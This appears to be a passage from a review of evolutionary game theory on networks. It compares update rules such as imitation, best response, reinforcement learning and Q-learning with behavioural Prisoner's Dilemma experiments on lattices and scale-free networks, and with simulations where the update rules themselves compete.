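Reinforcement learning was the only rule under which the players' probabilities gathered around a stable value between 0 and 1, whatever the starting point. A rough calculation for S = −0.5 and A = 0.5 shows where this value comes from. Suppose that everyone cooperates with the same probability c and has many neighbours. A defector earns 1.5c per game, so it is satisfied only if c is above 1/3. A cooperator earns 1.5c − 0.5 and is satisfied only if c is above 2/3. Between these values, defectors are content and cooperators are not, so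 cooperation declines. Below 1/3, everyone is dissatisfied and becomes less likely to repeat its last action. The two effects balance when

c²(1 − 1.5c) = (1 − c)²(0.5 − 1.5c),

which gives c ≈ 0.28. With ten neighbours instead of many, chance differences between neighbourhoods raise this to about 0.3, the lower end of the range in the table. The balance pulls every player towards the same probability, so clusters of unusually cooperative players do not last.

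If players aspire to more than the payoff for mutual cooperation, as with A = 1.25, mutual defection disappoints them far more than mutual cooperation does and pushes them back towards cooperating. When Cimini and Sánchez let aspirations adapt to recent payoffs, the aspirations settled between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and the network again had no effect. With very fast learning (λ near 1), the probabilities of cooperating did not settle.

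Cimini and Sánchez conclude that network reciprocity is absent whenever players ignore others' payoffs. This is well supported for the Prisoner's Dilemma and these rules. Their results for the Moran rule are harder to reconcile with earlier work by Roca and colleagues, who found almost no cooperation under it in the Prisoner's Dilemma on lattices when all players updated their strategies at once. One difference is that each player in the earlier work either always cooperated or always defected, but nobody has isolated the effect of this.

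### Best response in Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt

The conclusion is less secure in other games. In a Snowdrift game with S = 2 − T, a player using best response cooperates if fewer than a fraction 2 − T of its neighbours do, which is also the level of cooperation in a well-mixed population. In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents* (2005), Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues simulated this rule on a 100 by 100 lattice. With eight neighbours, cooperation was about 0.7 at T = 1.2, below the well-mixed level of 0.8, and about 0.3 at T = 1.8, above the well-mixed level of 0.2. Hauert and Doebeli had found the reverse under the replicator rule, with cooperation above the well-mixed level at low T and below it at high T.

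Cooperation also persisted at every temptation T, whereas under the replicator rule it disappeared at high T. At T = 1.9, a player with eight neighbours cooperates only if all of them defect. Once nobody wants to change, every cooperator has only defecting neighbours and every defector has at least one cooperating neighbour. The sparsest such arrangement has one cooperator in each three-by-three block, and the densest has one in each two-by-two block. Between 11% and 25% of players must therefore cooperate, compared with 10% in a well-mixed population. At T = 1.1, the same reasoning with the roles reversed gives 75% to 89%, compared with 90% in a well-mixed population.

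The level of cooperation also changes in steps as the temptation T rises, because a player can have only a whole number of cooperating neighbours. A small change in T usually leaves every player's decision the same.

In *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) reproduced both studies on the same lattice and extended them to the whole range of games. Averaged over all Snowdrift games, best response on the lattice gave the same level of cooperation as in a well-mixed population. When half of the players cooperated at first, the results on random, small-world and scale-free networks were also practically identical to those in the well-mixed population, apart from slight differences in the steps in Snowdrift. Longer runs, slower revision and having players revise one at a time did not change this.

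The exception was the Stag Hunt when the starting population was not evenly split. With T = 0.2 and S = −0.6, the tipping point is 43% cooperators, so a well-mixed population that starts with a third cooperating moves to full defection. Roca and colleagues show a run on the eight-neighbour lattice that began with the same share of cooperators and ended in full cooperation.

Cooperation spreads through kinks in the border between the two strategies. At a straight border, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 0.6 and would earn 3 + 5S = 0 by cooperating, so it does not switch. The cooperators on the other side do not switch either. But a defector at a kink has four cooperating neighbours. It earns 0.8 and would earn 4 + 4S = 1.6 by cooperating, so it switches and the kink moves along the border. Clusters of cooperators with kinks in their borders grow, while those with only straight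 or diagonal borders can stop growing. Some runs ended in a mixture for this reason, but such runs became negligibly rare on larger lattices.

At a kink, cooperators advance if S > T − 1, the same condition under which cooperation wins in a well-mixed population that starts half cooperative. On the lattice, a population that starts with one third or two thirds cooperators therefore ends up much like one that starts with half. The lattice can help or harm cooperation, depending on the initial share of cooperators.

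### Why best response breaks up clusters in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A cooperator with m cooperating neighbours out of k would change its payoff by

m(T − 1) − (k − m)S

if it defected. Inside a cluster, where m = k, the change is k(T − 1). With eight neighbours and T = 1.5, a cooperator in the interior earns 8 and would earn 12 by defecting. Under imitation this opportunity is harmless, because the player has no defecting neighbour to copy and defectors can attack only at the edge. Under best response the player needs no example, so defection appears in the middle of the cluster. The same happens to a cooperating hub, however successful it is.

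Roca and colleagues (2012) conclude that cooperative clusters and hubs both depend on imitation. This is right for games with T above 1. In the Stag Hunt, however, T is below 1, so a cooperator inside a cluster would lose by defecting. Clusters can therefore survive and grow under best response, which is why the lattice still affects the game.

Breaking up clusters does not always reduce cooperation. *Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma* (2023) adds a third strategy to the Prisoner's Dilemma, and at some payoffs this strategy and defection form a Snowdrift game. At those payoffs, imitation led to less cooperation on a lattice than in a well-mixed population, but best response removed this disadvantage.

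### A replicator equation for every player

Players also ignore their neighbours' payoffs when each node has its own replicator equation and shifts gradually towards the strategy that gives it the higher payoff. Madeo and Mocenni (2013), in *A New Mathematical Model for Evolutionary Games on Finite Networks of Players*, derive this model by imagining that each node contains an infinite population. Each individual plays against random members of the neighbouring nodes, but competes and reproduces only within its own node. The fraction of cooperators in node v, x_v, then follows an ordinary replicator equation, which is linked to those of the other nodes through the payoffs.

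Let y be the average of x over the neighbours of v, and k_v their number. Then

dx_v/dt = x_v(1 − x_v) k_v [y(1 − T) + (1 − y)S].

If T > 1 and S < 0, the bracket is negative for every y, so x_v falls towards zero.

The network does not affect this result, because y can change only how fast cooperation declines. But the argument requires S < 0. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, the bracket is y(1 − T), which is zero once the neighbours defect. For example, suppose two linked players have T = 1.5, and one starts at x = 0.99 and the other at x = 0.01. The equations keep the ratio of their values of 1 − x constant, so the second player moves to full defection while the first stays at about 0.99. By then, the first player has nothing to gain by defecting, because its neighbour is a defector. In simulations on six-node networks, Madeo and Mocenni likewise found that some cooperation could survive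 at T = 1.5.

To obtain cooperation in the strict Prisoner's Dilemma, Madeo and Mocenni (2018), in *Self-regulation promotes cooperation in social networks*, added a term for a virtual game that each player plays against itself:

dx_v/dt = x_v(1 − x_v) {k_v [y(1 − T) + (1 − y)S] − β_v [x_v(1 − T) + (1 − x_v)S]}.

Here β_v is the strength of self-regulation, not the intensity of selection. Both square brackets are negative, so the new term pushes the player towards cooperation. They prove that full cooperation is stable if β_v is above k_v for every player. If β_v is above ρk_v for every player, the population reaches full cooperation from any start in which everyone cooperates at least a little. The number ρ is the ratio of the larger to the smaller of the temptation T − 1 and the risk −S. For example, with T = 1.5 and S = −0.25, ρ is 2, and a player with ten neighbours needs a β_v above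 20.

These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary. In simulations with 100 players, some cooperated at lower values, and in games where risk outweighed temptation, a few cooperators could lead their neighbours to cooperate. On scale-free networks with β_v = 15 for everyone, players with few neighbours cooperated and hubs defected, the opposite of what happens under the replicator rule with total payoffs.

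Cooperation in this model comes from the added term, not the network. If all players have the same x and k, the two terms combine into (k − β)[x(1 − T) + (1 − x)S], so raising β above k reverses the incentive to defect. The theorem gives the strength of inner motive needed for cooperation, which increases with each additional neighbour.

### Copying at random some of the time

Real players might sometimes compare payoffs and sometimes copy others blindly. *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation* (Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues, 2014) modelled this by having players use the voter model with probability q and a payoff-based rule otherwise. The simulations had 3,000 players on random and scale-free networks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, T was 1.4, S was 0, and the payoff for mutual defection, ε, was between 0 and 0.5. A higher ε makes the dilemma harsher.

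When the payoff-based rule was unconditional imitation, most runs ended with everyone using the same strategy, and at low ε this was often cooperation. At ε = 0.05, a small amount of random copying raised cooperation slightly above its level under unconditional imitation alone, but cooperation fell towards zero as q increased further. Cooperators and defectors coexisted in a region at low ε and high q, where the time for everyone to reach the same strategy grew exponentially with population size.

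When the replicator rule replaced unconditional imitation, populations always became uniform, and at most 15% of runs ended in full cooperation. Random copying made full cooperation even rarer. Under a version of the Moran rule that leaves out the player itself, the final strategy was nearly random, with some bias towards defection, and cooperation declined more slowly as q rose.

Vilone and colleagues describe random copying as noise at the borders between strategies, since a player whose neighbours all share its strategy cannot change. A little random copying can therefore help under unconditional imitation by disturbing borders that would otherwise freeze, as in the mixed rules that Roca and colleagues tested on lattices, without bringing defectors into the middle of a cluster. The type of network made little difference, although fewer neighbours per player widened the range of cooperation.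 Cooperation still depended on having a network, because a well-mixed population always ended in full defection.

### Players who learn the value of each action

Recent work has turned to Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning in computer science. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, suggest that the usual assumption of imitation may partly explain why models and behavioural experiments disagree. A Q-learning player keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s. After taking an action, earning π and finding itself in a new situation s′, it changes the entry to

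(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions available next. The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. The player normally takes the action with the highest value but occasionally acts at random, so neither strategy can disappear for good.

Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, placed players who ignore their neighbours' payoffs on a square lattice, where each played the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours. The players knew only their own last action and payoff. Cooperation was low but stayed above zero at every temptation up to T = 2, whereas under the Fermi rule cooperators quickly die out. Mangold and colleagues explain that the players learn that nobody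 earns anything if everyone defects. The weak Prisoner's Dilemma is also a mild test of cooperation, and the 2% of moves made at random guarantee about 1% cooperation on their own.

Removing players from the lattice raised cooperation because players without neighbours chose at random, not because the remaining players learned to cooperate. At a density of 10%, many players had no neighbours, and their random choices brought cooperation close to one half.

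In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) used a strict but mild Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, and let players see how many of their neighbours had cooperated. They varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12 on a 50 by 50 lattice and ran each simulation for two million rounds. Cooperation persisted and was highest with three neighbours. With one neighbour, almost all cooperation came from random moves. With three, players cooperated for about six rounds in a row and then defected for about 15, which would put cooperation near 30%. With 12, a player rarely cooperated for more than one round in a row.

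Ku and colleagues attribute the peak to how much players can learn. A player with 12 neighbours has 13 situations to learn about, many of which rarely occur, so its estimates stay poor and its behaviour erratic. A player with one neighbour has too little information to find opportunities for mutual cooperation. Patience also matters, since cooperation was negligible for every number of neighbours when γ was 0.7 or lower.

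Cooperators formed no visible clusters. A calculation that ignores the spatial arrangement reproduced the overall trend, though less accurately when players had two to four neighbours. The number of neighbours therefore matters here even though players never compare payoffs, which limits Cimini and Sánchez's conclusion. On scale-free networks, players with four neighbours cooperated most, and hubs almost never cooperated.

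Q-learning also supported cooperation in group games. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024), cooperation appeared, again without apparent clusters, once the group's contributions were multiplied by about 3.29, a lower threshold than under imitation. Cooperation failed if players quickly forgot past experience or gave little weight to the future.

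## Which update rule do people follow?

Researchers choose the update rule in a simulation, but in an experiment they try to work out which rule people follow from the choices they make. The participants play many rounds of a social dilemma with their neighbours on a network, usually for money. Most of these experiments use the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel published an early experiment in 2007, with players on a circle or in separate groups. Some players learned what each neighbour had earned, and others learned only the separate averages for nearby cooperators and defectors. The two treatments gave the same results, with less cooperation than theory predicted, which suggested that people rarely imitate success. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, object that players in both treatments could see which strategy was earning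 more, so the comparison could not show whether payoffs affected their choices.

### Sixteen players on a lattice

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) divided 400 biology students into groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a four-by-four lattice with joined edges, so everyone had four neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents and mutual defection 10 cents. A defector earned 40 cents from a cooperator, who got nothing. In the notation used here, S = −0.5 and T = 1.5. After each round, players saw their neighbours' choices and earnings.

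In 15 groups, players kept the same neighbours throughout, while in the other ten, the computer moved everyone to a new position after every round. About 70% of players cooperated at first in both treatments, and cooperation then declined in both, with no significant difference between them. No stable clusters of cooperators formed.

At the start, 62% of choices matched the strategy of the best earner among the player and their neighbours. The share that did not match fell from 38% to about 15% by the end. A random choice between two strategies matches half the time, so Traulsen and colleagues doubled the non-matching share to estimate how often players chose at random. They estimated that about three quarters of the early choices and 30% of the last ones were random.

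Players also changed strategy when they had nobody to copy. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators defected in the next round with probability 0.28, and a defector surrounded by defectors cooperated with probability 0.25. Most models assume that such spontaneous changes are much rarer.

When a player had a neighbour with the other strategy, the player was more likely to switch the more the neighbour's payoff exceeded their own. Traulsen and colleagues fitted the Fermi rule to these choices and found an intensity of selection of β = 1.20. They consider this too strong for results on weak selection to always apply. Defectors were less willing to switch than cooperators.

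*The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary by Helbing and Yu, suggests that this exploration prevents neighbours from building up cooperation within the time an experiment can last. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) examined whether the small lattice also kept cooperation low. They fitted three rules to the same data and simulated them on larger lattices. With the fitted amount of random choice, fixed and changing neighbours produced the same level of cooperation. The lattice raised cooperation only when they removed random choice from unconditional imitation. Adding more players who behaved like these students would therefore probably not have changed the result.

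### Hundreds of players, with and without hubs

*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) came closer to Nowak and May's simulations. In Madrid, 169 students played on a 13 by 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other outcomes paid nothing, making the game a weak Prisoner's Dilemma with T of about 1.43. The instructions called the actions blue and yellow so that the words would not influence anyone.

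The same students played in three parts. In the first part, with fixed neighbours, more than half cooperated at the start, but cooperation fell to about 20% over some 25 rounds. In the second, the computer shuffled positions after every round, and cooperation stayed near 20%. In the third, the students again had fixed neighbours, and cooperation started at 32% and fell back sooner. When Grujić and colleagues simulated unconditional imitation on the same lattice with the same payoffs, the population always ended with either no cooperation or almost full cooperation.

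The largest of these experiments took place in Zaragoza. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, placed 625 people on a lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. The payoffs had the same ratios as in Madrid. Cooperation followed nearly the same curve on both networks, dropping quickly from about 60% to 40% and then slowly to about 30%. There was no clear difference in cooperation between people with many neighbours and others, though there were too few people with many neighbours for a precise estimate.

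This result is strong evidence that people on a network with hubs do not cooperate more by default, but weaker evidence against the hub mechanism that Santos and Pacheco found in simulations. Players in Zaragoza saw their neighbours' payoffs divided by the number of games each had played, so even players who copied successful neighbours would not have seen the large totals that make hubs worth copying.

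*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had already predicted that the two networks would give the same result. Its simulated players behaved like the people in Madrid, and cooperation fell to a low level that depended on the mix of player types but not on the network. The network mainly affected how earnings were distributed. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) described the Zaragoza data well with a model that leaves out the network.

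Group games gave a similar result. In *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, Suri and Watts (2010) ran 113 online experiments, each with 24 people contributing to shared pools with their neighbours. The networks ranged from separate, fully connected groups to a random regular network. The type of network had no significant effect on average contributions.

### How chance can look like imitation

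The simplest test for unconditional imitation is to count how often players do what the best earner nearby has just done. This count is misleading by itself because, with only two actions, players who ignore their neighbours will often match the best earner by luck. The best earner is also nearly always a defector in these games, so anyone who defects seems to be imitating.

Researchers therefore compare the count with shuffled data. They keep each player's sequence of actions but move the players to random positions on the lattice, so that a player's new neighbours cannot have influenced that player. Repeating this a thousand times or more shows how much apparent imitation arises by chance.

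In the Madrid experiment, more than 70% of choices matched the best earner's, but the figure was about the same in the shuffled data. No player said in the questionnaire afterwards that they had copied the best neighbour. In the data from Traulsen and colleagues, about 75% of choices matched, slightly but significantly more than in the shuffled data. Some players may have copied the best earner some of the time, but most of the matches occurred because defection was so common.

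The same shuffling supports a different rule. Grujić and colleagues sorted the Madrid choices by the player's own move in the previous round and by how many neighbours had cooperated in it. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again when more of their neighbours had too. In the third part, they cooperated more than half the time when at least three of their eight neighbours had. Players who had just defected rarely cooperated, and were slightly less likely to do so when more neighbours had. Shuffling the players removed the effect of the neighbours.

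Grujić and colleagues call this behaviour moody conditional cooperation. Conditional cooperation, in which people cooperate more when others do, was already known from public goods experiments. The "mood" is the effect of the player's own last move. In the first part, 125 of the 169 players were conditional cooperators, 41 nearly always defected and 3 nearly always cooperated. By the third part, the numbers were 91, 69 and 9. A simulation in which everyone followed the average rule reproduced the overall level of cooperation, but only a simulation with this mix of players also reproduced the spread of earnings.

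Alternatively, people may cooperate until a neighbour defects and then defect for good, a strategy known as GRIM. The pattern in the data would then come from a few early rounds. To check this, Grujić and colleagues compared the first 20 rounds with the last 20 and found that players who had just cooperated behaved the same way in both. In Zaragoza, however, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues saw a small, steady flow of players towards defection, which they describe as a generalised form of GRIM. This flow would explain why cooperation there kept declining slowly.

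It is less clear why people respond to their neighbours' cooperation. In the Madrid experiment, the positive response disappeared when neighbours changed every round, which suggests that players were rewarding or punishing people they would meet again. But Grujić, Röhl and colleagues found the same moody behaviour with both fixed and changing neighbours in the data from Traulsen and colleagues. The Madrid students had played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours before their neighbours began to change, whereas the groups with changing neighbours in the other experiment were new to the game. The Madrid players may have learned from experience that reciprocating was pointless once their neighbours kept changing.

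### Copying success or responding to cooperation?

The experiment by Traulsen and colleagues seemed to show that people copy according to payoffs, while the Madrid experiment seemed to show that they respond to what their neighbours do. These behaviours are hard to tell apart because payoffs depend on how many neighbours cooperate.

In the game that Traulsen and colleagues used, a player who defects only because few neighbours cooperated will seem to be responding to a large payoff difference. A cooperator whose four neighbours all defect earns nothing, while each of those defectors earns at least 70 cents because it has at least one cooperating neighbour. The best of them is therefore between 70 cents and €1.60 ahead. If three neighbours cooperate, the cooperator earns 90 cents, and the remaining defector is at most 70 cents ahead and may be behind.

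Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues separated the two explanations in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014) by reanalysing the lattice data from all three experiments. The Fermi curve fitted well only in the data from Traulsen and colleagues. When Grujić and colleagues split those data by the number of cooperating neighbours, the payoff difference no longer predicted who would switch, and nearly all the points fell within the range of the shuffled data. Simulated moody conditional cooperators, whose rule did not use payoffs, produced curves like those of the Fermi rule, but simulated players who followed the fitted Fermi rule did not behave like moody conditional cooperators.

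This is good evidence that conditional cooperation explains most of the pattern. It doesn't rule out an effect of payoffs, because splitting the data leaves few observations in some groups. For example, the experiment included only 45 cases of a cooperator surrounded by cooperators. Researchers also can't observe which neighbour a player considered, so they compare each player with the best earner that used the other strategy. The Fermi and replicator rules instead have players pick a neighbour at random.

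Moody conditional cooperation describes what people do from one round to the next but not how they come to behave that way. In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014), Cimini and Sánchez let the strength of the conditional response evolve under the update rules they had compared in their other work. Only reinforcement learning led to stable behaviour like that in the experiments.

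### Does seeing others' success change behaviour?

A more direct test is to hide neighbours' earnings from some players. Grujić and Lenaerts ran 50 rounds on four-by-four lattices with 144 people, mostly students in Brussels. Eighty of them saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, and 64 saw only the actions. Players earned 5 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 6 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

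In both treatments, cooperation started at about 50% and fell to between 30% and 40%. The distributions of cooperation and earnings across players did not differ significantly between treatments, but the treatments differed in when people switched. In Grujić and Lenaerts's fitted statistical model, a player with no payoff difference switched with probability 0.29 in either treatment. With a difference of 10 points, the probability rose to 0.44 if players could see the payoffs and 0.35 if they could not.

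People who could not see any payoffs still seemed to respond to them, as the 2014 reanalysis would lead one to expect. But the response was more than twice as steep when the payoffs were visible, so some of it depends on seeing them. Grujić and Lenaerts note that players may have been reacting emotionally to unequal earnings, without meaning to imitate anyone. Their model also treats each player's 50 choices as independent, although choices by the same person are related, so the evidence is weaker than such small p-values would normally indicate.

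According to the model, players who saw payoffs cooperated somewhat less, probably because defectors usually earned more, which gave players a reason to copy them.

Pieter van den Berg, Lucas Molleman and Franz Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, found a similar effect by grouping people according to how they learn. They separated people who mainly looked at what the majority was doing from people who mainly looked at who was successful. In a social dilemma, the groups that followed the majority cooperated considerably more than those that followed success. The same researchers had reported in 2014 that people tend to learn the same way across different kinds of games. A single rule fitted to a whole population may therefore average over people who attend to payoffs and people who ignore them.

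### Stable cooperation on fixed networks

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) obtained a different result in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*. They varied the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, and the number of neighbours, k. Cooperation was high and stable when b/c was above k, the theoretical threshold for death-birth updating. It declined when b/c was at or below k, or when the players changed neighbours. According to *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018), experiments of this kind use rings of players with two, four or six neighbours and b/c ratios of 2, 4 or 6.

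To compare other experiments with this threshold, Grujić and Lenaerts use a ratio that is defined for any Prisoner's Dilemma and equals b/c in the donation game. In the notation used here, it is

(T − S + 1)/(T − S − 1).

It exceeds k exactly when T − S < (k + 1)/(k − 1), which is the general condition for death-birth updating under weak selection. The table applies this condition to the four lattice experiments.

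| Experiment | Neighbours (k) | S | T | Ratio | Above k? | Cooperation, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | no | 70% to about 15% |
| Grujić and colleagues, Madrid | 8 | 0 | 1.43 | 5.7 | no | above 50% to about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 0 | 1.43 | 5.7 | yes | 60% to about 30% |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 4 | −0.25 | 1.25 | 5 | yes | 50% to between 30% and 40% |

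The threshold can account for the decline in the first two experiments but not in the other two. Grujić and Lenaerts chose their payoffs to meet the condition and expected 45% to 60% cooperation, based on the results of Rand and colleagues. They suggest that the ratio may have to exceed the number of neighbours by a wider margin. Seeing payoffs cannot be the main reason for the difference, because cooperation was also low when they hid the payoffs.

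The findings are easier to reconcile if the threshold does not come from death-birth updating. A finding that cooperation depends on b/c and k does not establish that people imitate, and *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* notes that these experiments did not document imitation. In the paper's model, players choose strategies by predicting their future payoffs, and cooperation takes over if the return exceeds a threshold that grows with the number of neighbours.

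A rough calculation shows how conditional cooperation could have the same effect. Suppose that people respond to the fraction of their neighbours who cooperate, and that their chance of cooperating is higher by m when all of them do than when none do. A player who cooperates pays kc. This raises each neighbour's chance of cooperating in the next round by m/k, so the player can expect an extra benefit of mb from its k neighbours together. Cooperating pays for itself if

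b/c > k/m.

If people respond as strongly as possible, m is 1 and the condition is b/c > k, as under death-birth updating. With a weaker response, the threshold is higher. In the data of Grujić and Lenaerts, each additional cooperating neighbour raised the chance of cooperating by about 2.7 percentage points, so m was about 0.11 and the threshold about 36. If the neighbours' extra cooperation also persists into later rounds as strongly as their model implies, the threshold falls to about 24, still far above the actual b/c of 5. For the same condition to explain the results of Rand and colleagues, people on their networks would have to respond much more strongly. Comparing individual choices in the two experiments could test this.

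Experiments on small groups also suggest that the number of partners matters. In an experiment by Eke Rubini, Grujić and Cabrales, people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in groups of two to five. In pairs, cooperation fell at first and then rose above 80%, while larger groups behaved differently. When everyone has eight neighbours, a player's choice is only one of the eight that each neighbour responds to, whereas a single partner responds to that choice alone.

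### Unconditional imitation and the replicator rule

Very few people, if any, follow unconditional imitation strictly. The rule requires every choice to match the best earner's, but only 63% to 76% did in the three lattice experiments that Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues reanalysed. Imitation does not have to be perfect for clusters to form, although they argue that it does. In simulations by Roca and colleagues, cooperation survived and even grew when players sometimes followed another imitative rule. But those players could copy only strategies that a neighbour was using, so defection could not start inside a cluster of cooperators, whereas people sometimes defect even when everyone around them cooperates.

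Cimini and Sánchez consider unconditional imitation the only imitative rule that the experiments have not fully ruled out, and only if people make mistakes in about 30% of their choices. At that rate, the probability that a cooperator and its four cooperating neighbours all cooperate again in the next round is only 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The rule might still describe some of what people do, but it would no longer have the effect that made it important in simulations.

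Under the replicator rule, a player cannot change strategy when all its neighbours share its strategy. Traulsen and colleagues observed 1,400 cases of a defector surrounded by defectors, and in about 350 of them the player cooperated in the next round. Adding spontaneous changes to the rule would allow this, but those changes would then explain much of the data. A player also cannot copy a neighbour that earned less, and in this experiment the cooperators next to a defector had usually earned less than the defector.

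The best evidence for the replicator rule is that people who can see payoffs are more likely to switch when the difference is large. The Fermi rule makes the same prediction but also allows people to copy someone who earned less. Grujić and Lenaerts consider a rule of that kind the more likely description of their data. Neither they nor Traulsen and colleagues tested whether the chance of switching is proportional to the payoff difference, the property that connects the replicator rule to the replicator equation.

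## Which rules survive when the rules themselves compete?

Experiments with people are evidence against several update rules in their strict form, but they do not show which rule modellers should use. Another way to choose a rule is to let the rules compete in simulations. Each player has an update rule as well as a strategy, and a player who copies a neighbour can adopt both, so rules can spread or die out just as cooperation can.

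Moyano and Sánchez proposed such contests because the update rule largely determines whether a lattice supports cooperation, and modellers had been choosing rules without an evolutionary reason. They argued that the case for network reciprocity would be stronger if selection favoured rules that support cooperation. If only rules that let cooperation collapse survived, it would be hard to claim that networks promote cooperation. A player who copies both a neighbour's strategy and its update rule can represent an individual replaced by that neighbour's offspring, or a person who picks up a behaviour together with a way of learning.

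### Three rules on a square lattice

Moyano and Sánchez placed 10,000 players on a square lattice, where each played the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours. Half the players cooperated at first, and each run lasted 10,000 rounds. Each run mixed two of three update rules: unconditional imitation, the replicator rule and the Moran rule. Their Moran rule excludes a player from the random draw that decides whom it copies, so it amounts to death-birth updating with everyone revising at once.

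In one contest, at T = 1.2, 12% of players began as unconditional imitators and the rest followed the Moran rule. When players never changed their rules, cooperators disappeared after about 300 rounds. When rules spread along with strategies, the imitators replaced every Moran player, and about three quarters of the population cooperated in the end.

The replicator rule did better still, almost eliminating the Moran rule even when only a quarter of the players started with the replicator rule. It also displaced unconditional imitation in most games, though a few imitators usually survived. Cooperation then fell close to zero, its level on this lattice when all players use the replicator rule, so the most successful rule was the worst of the three for cooperation. The results were much the same with eight neighbours and self-play, and when players revised one at a time.

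Without a network, no update rule has an advantage. In a well-mixed population of unconditional imitators and replicators, every cooperator eventually copies the strategy and update rule of a defector, and that defector's rule is a random draw from the population. Everyone ends up defecting, and each rule keeps its initial share.

### Why slow copying wins

A player loses its rule whenever it copies a neighbour with a different one, so rules that lead to frequent copying tend to disappear. In the earlier four-neighbour example, the defector always copies a neighbour under unconditional imitation or this version of the Moran rule, but does so with probability 1/16 under the replicator rule.

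The effect is clearest when everyone cooperates and all players earn the same. Replicators and unconditional imitators then never copy, because no neighbour earns more, but Moran players copy a random neighbour in every round. Suppose that 75% of players follow the Moran rule and that neighbours are drawn at random. A player keeps the rule only if the neighbour it copies also has it, so the share of Moran players falls to 56%, 32%, 10% and 1% in four rounds. The Moran rule also disappears on a lattice, but more slowly, because neighbours tend to share a rule.

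Moyano and Sánchez tested this explanation by slowing some players down. At T = 1.2, Moran players who revised every tenth round still lost to replicators, but those who revised every hundredth round spread and tended to drive the replicators out. But speed is not the only factor. When unconditional imitators who revised every hundredth round competed with others who revised every round, the faster ones survived at every temptation.

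The replicator rule succeeds on the lattice much more because replicators rarely change anything than because they do well in the game. This makes its success a weaker reason for using it in models.

### Random and scale-free networks

Cardillo, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2010), in *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, ran the same three contests on networks of 5,000 players with an average of six neighbours. The networks ranged from random ones to Barabási–Albert networks with large hubs. They averaged 100 runs for each temptation and starting mixture. The table compares their findings with those for the square lattice.

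| Contest | Square lattice | Random network | Scale-free network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator against Moran | replicators take over almost completely | replicators take over from any starting share | replicators take over from any starting share |
| Unconditional imitation against Moran | imitators prevail, but some Moran players survive at low T | cooperators are imitators, defectors are Moran players | the same split, unless more than 60% start as imitators, who then take over |
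| Replicator against unconditional imitation | replicators prevail, and a few imitators survive | replicators prevail, except for some cooperating imitators near T = 1.3 | replicators take over at high T, and some imitators survive at lower T |

On scale-free networks, the replicator rule outcompetes unconditional imitation and also supports more cooperation. A few surviving imitators raised cooperation above the level that replicators reach alone.

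On random networks, populations of replicators alone sustained cooperation only up to a temptation of about T = 1.2. When replicators competed with unconditional imitators, some cooperation lasted at higher temptations, and all of it came from the surviving imitators.

Cardillo and colleagues conclude that letting rules evolve generally leads to more cooperation in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma. This is true compared with a population of replicators. But on random networks, competition between unconditional imitation and the Moran rule produced less cooperation than unconditional imitation alone, and on the square lattice, adding replicators to a population of imitators usually destroyed cooperation.

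The split between imitating cooperators and Moran defectors is harder to explain. Cardillo and colleagues point out that imitators can cooperate in clusters, which accounts for the cooperators. For the defectors, they note that an imitator can't copy a Moran neighbour that earns no more than it does, while a Moran player can copy an imitator. But that asymmetry should turn Moran defectors into imitators, not the other way round.

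The outcome also depends on which rules take part. Cardillo and colleagues tested the rules only in pairs and say the result might differ if all three competed at once. Moyano and Sánchez had already found that a few players using a third rule could restart change in a frozen population and sometimes eliminate a rule that would otherwise have survived.

### Letting rules spread separately from strategies

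In these contests, a player who copies a strategy always copies the rule that comes with it. Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009), in *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, let players copy one without the other. All players followed the Fermi rule, but each had its own noise level K. A player compared its payoff with a neighbour's and then made two independent draws with the same probability, one for copying the strategy and one for copying the noise level.

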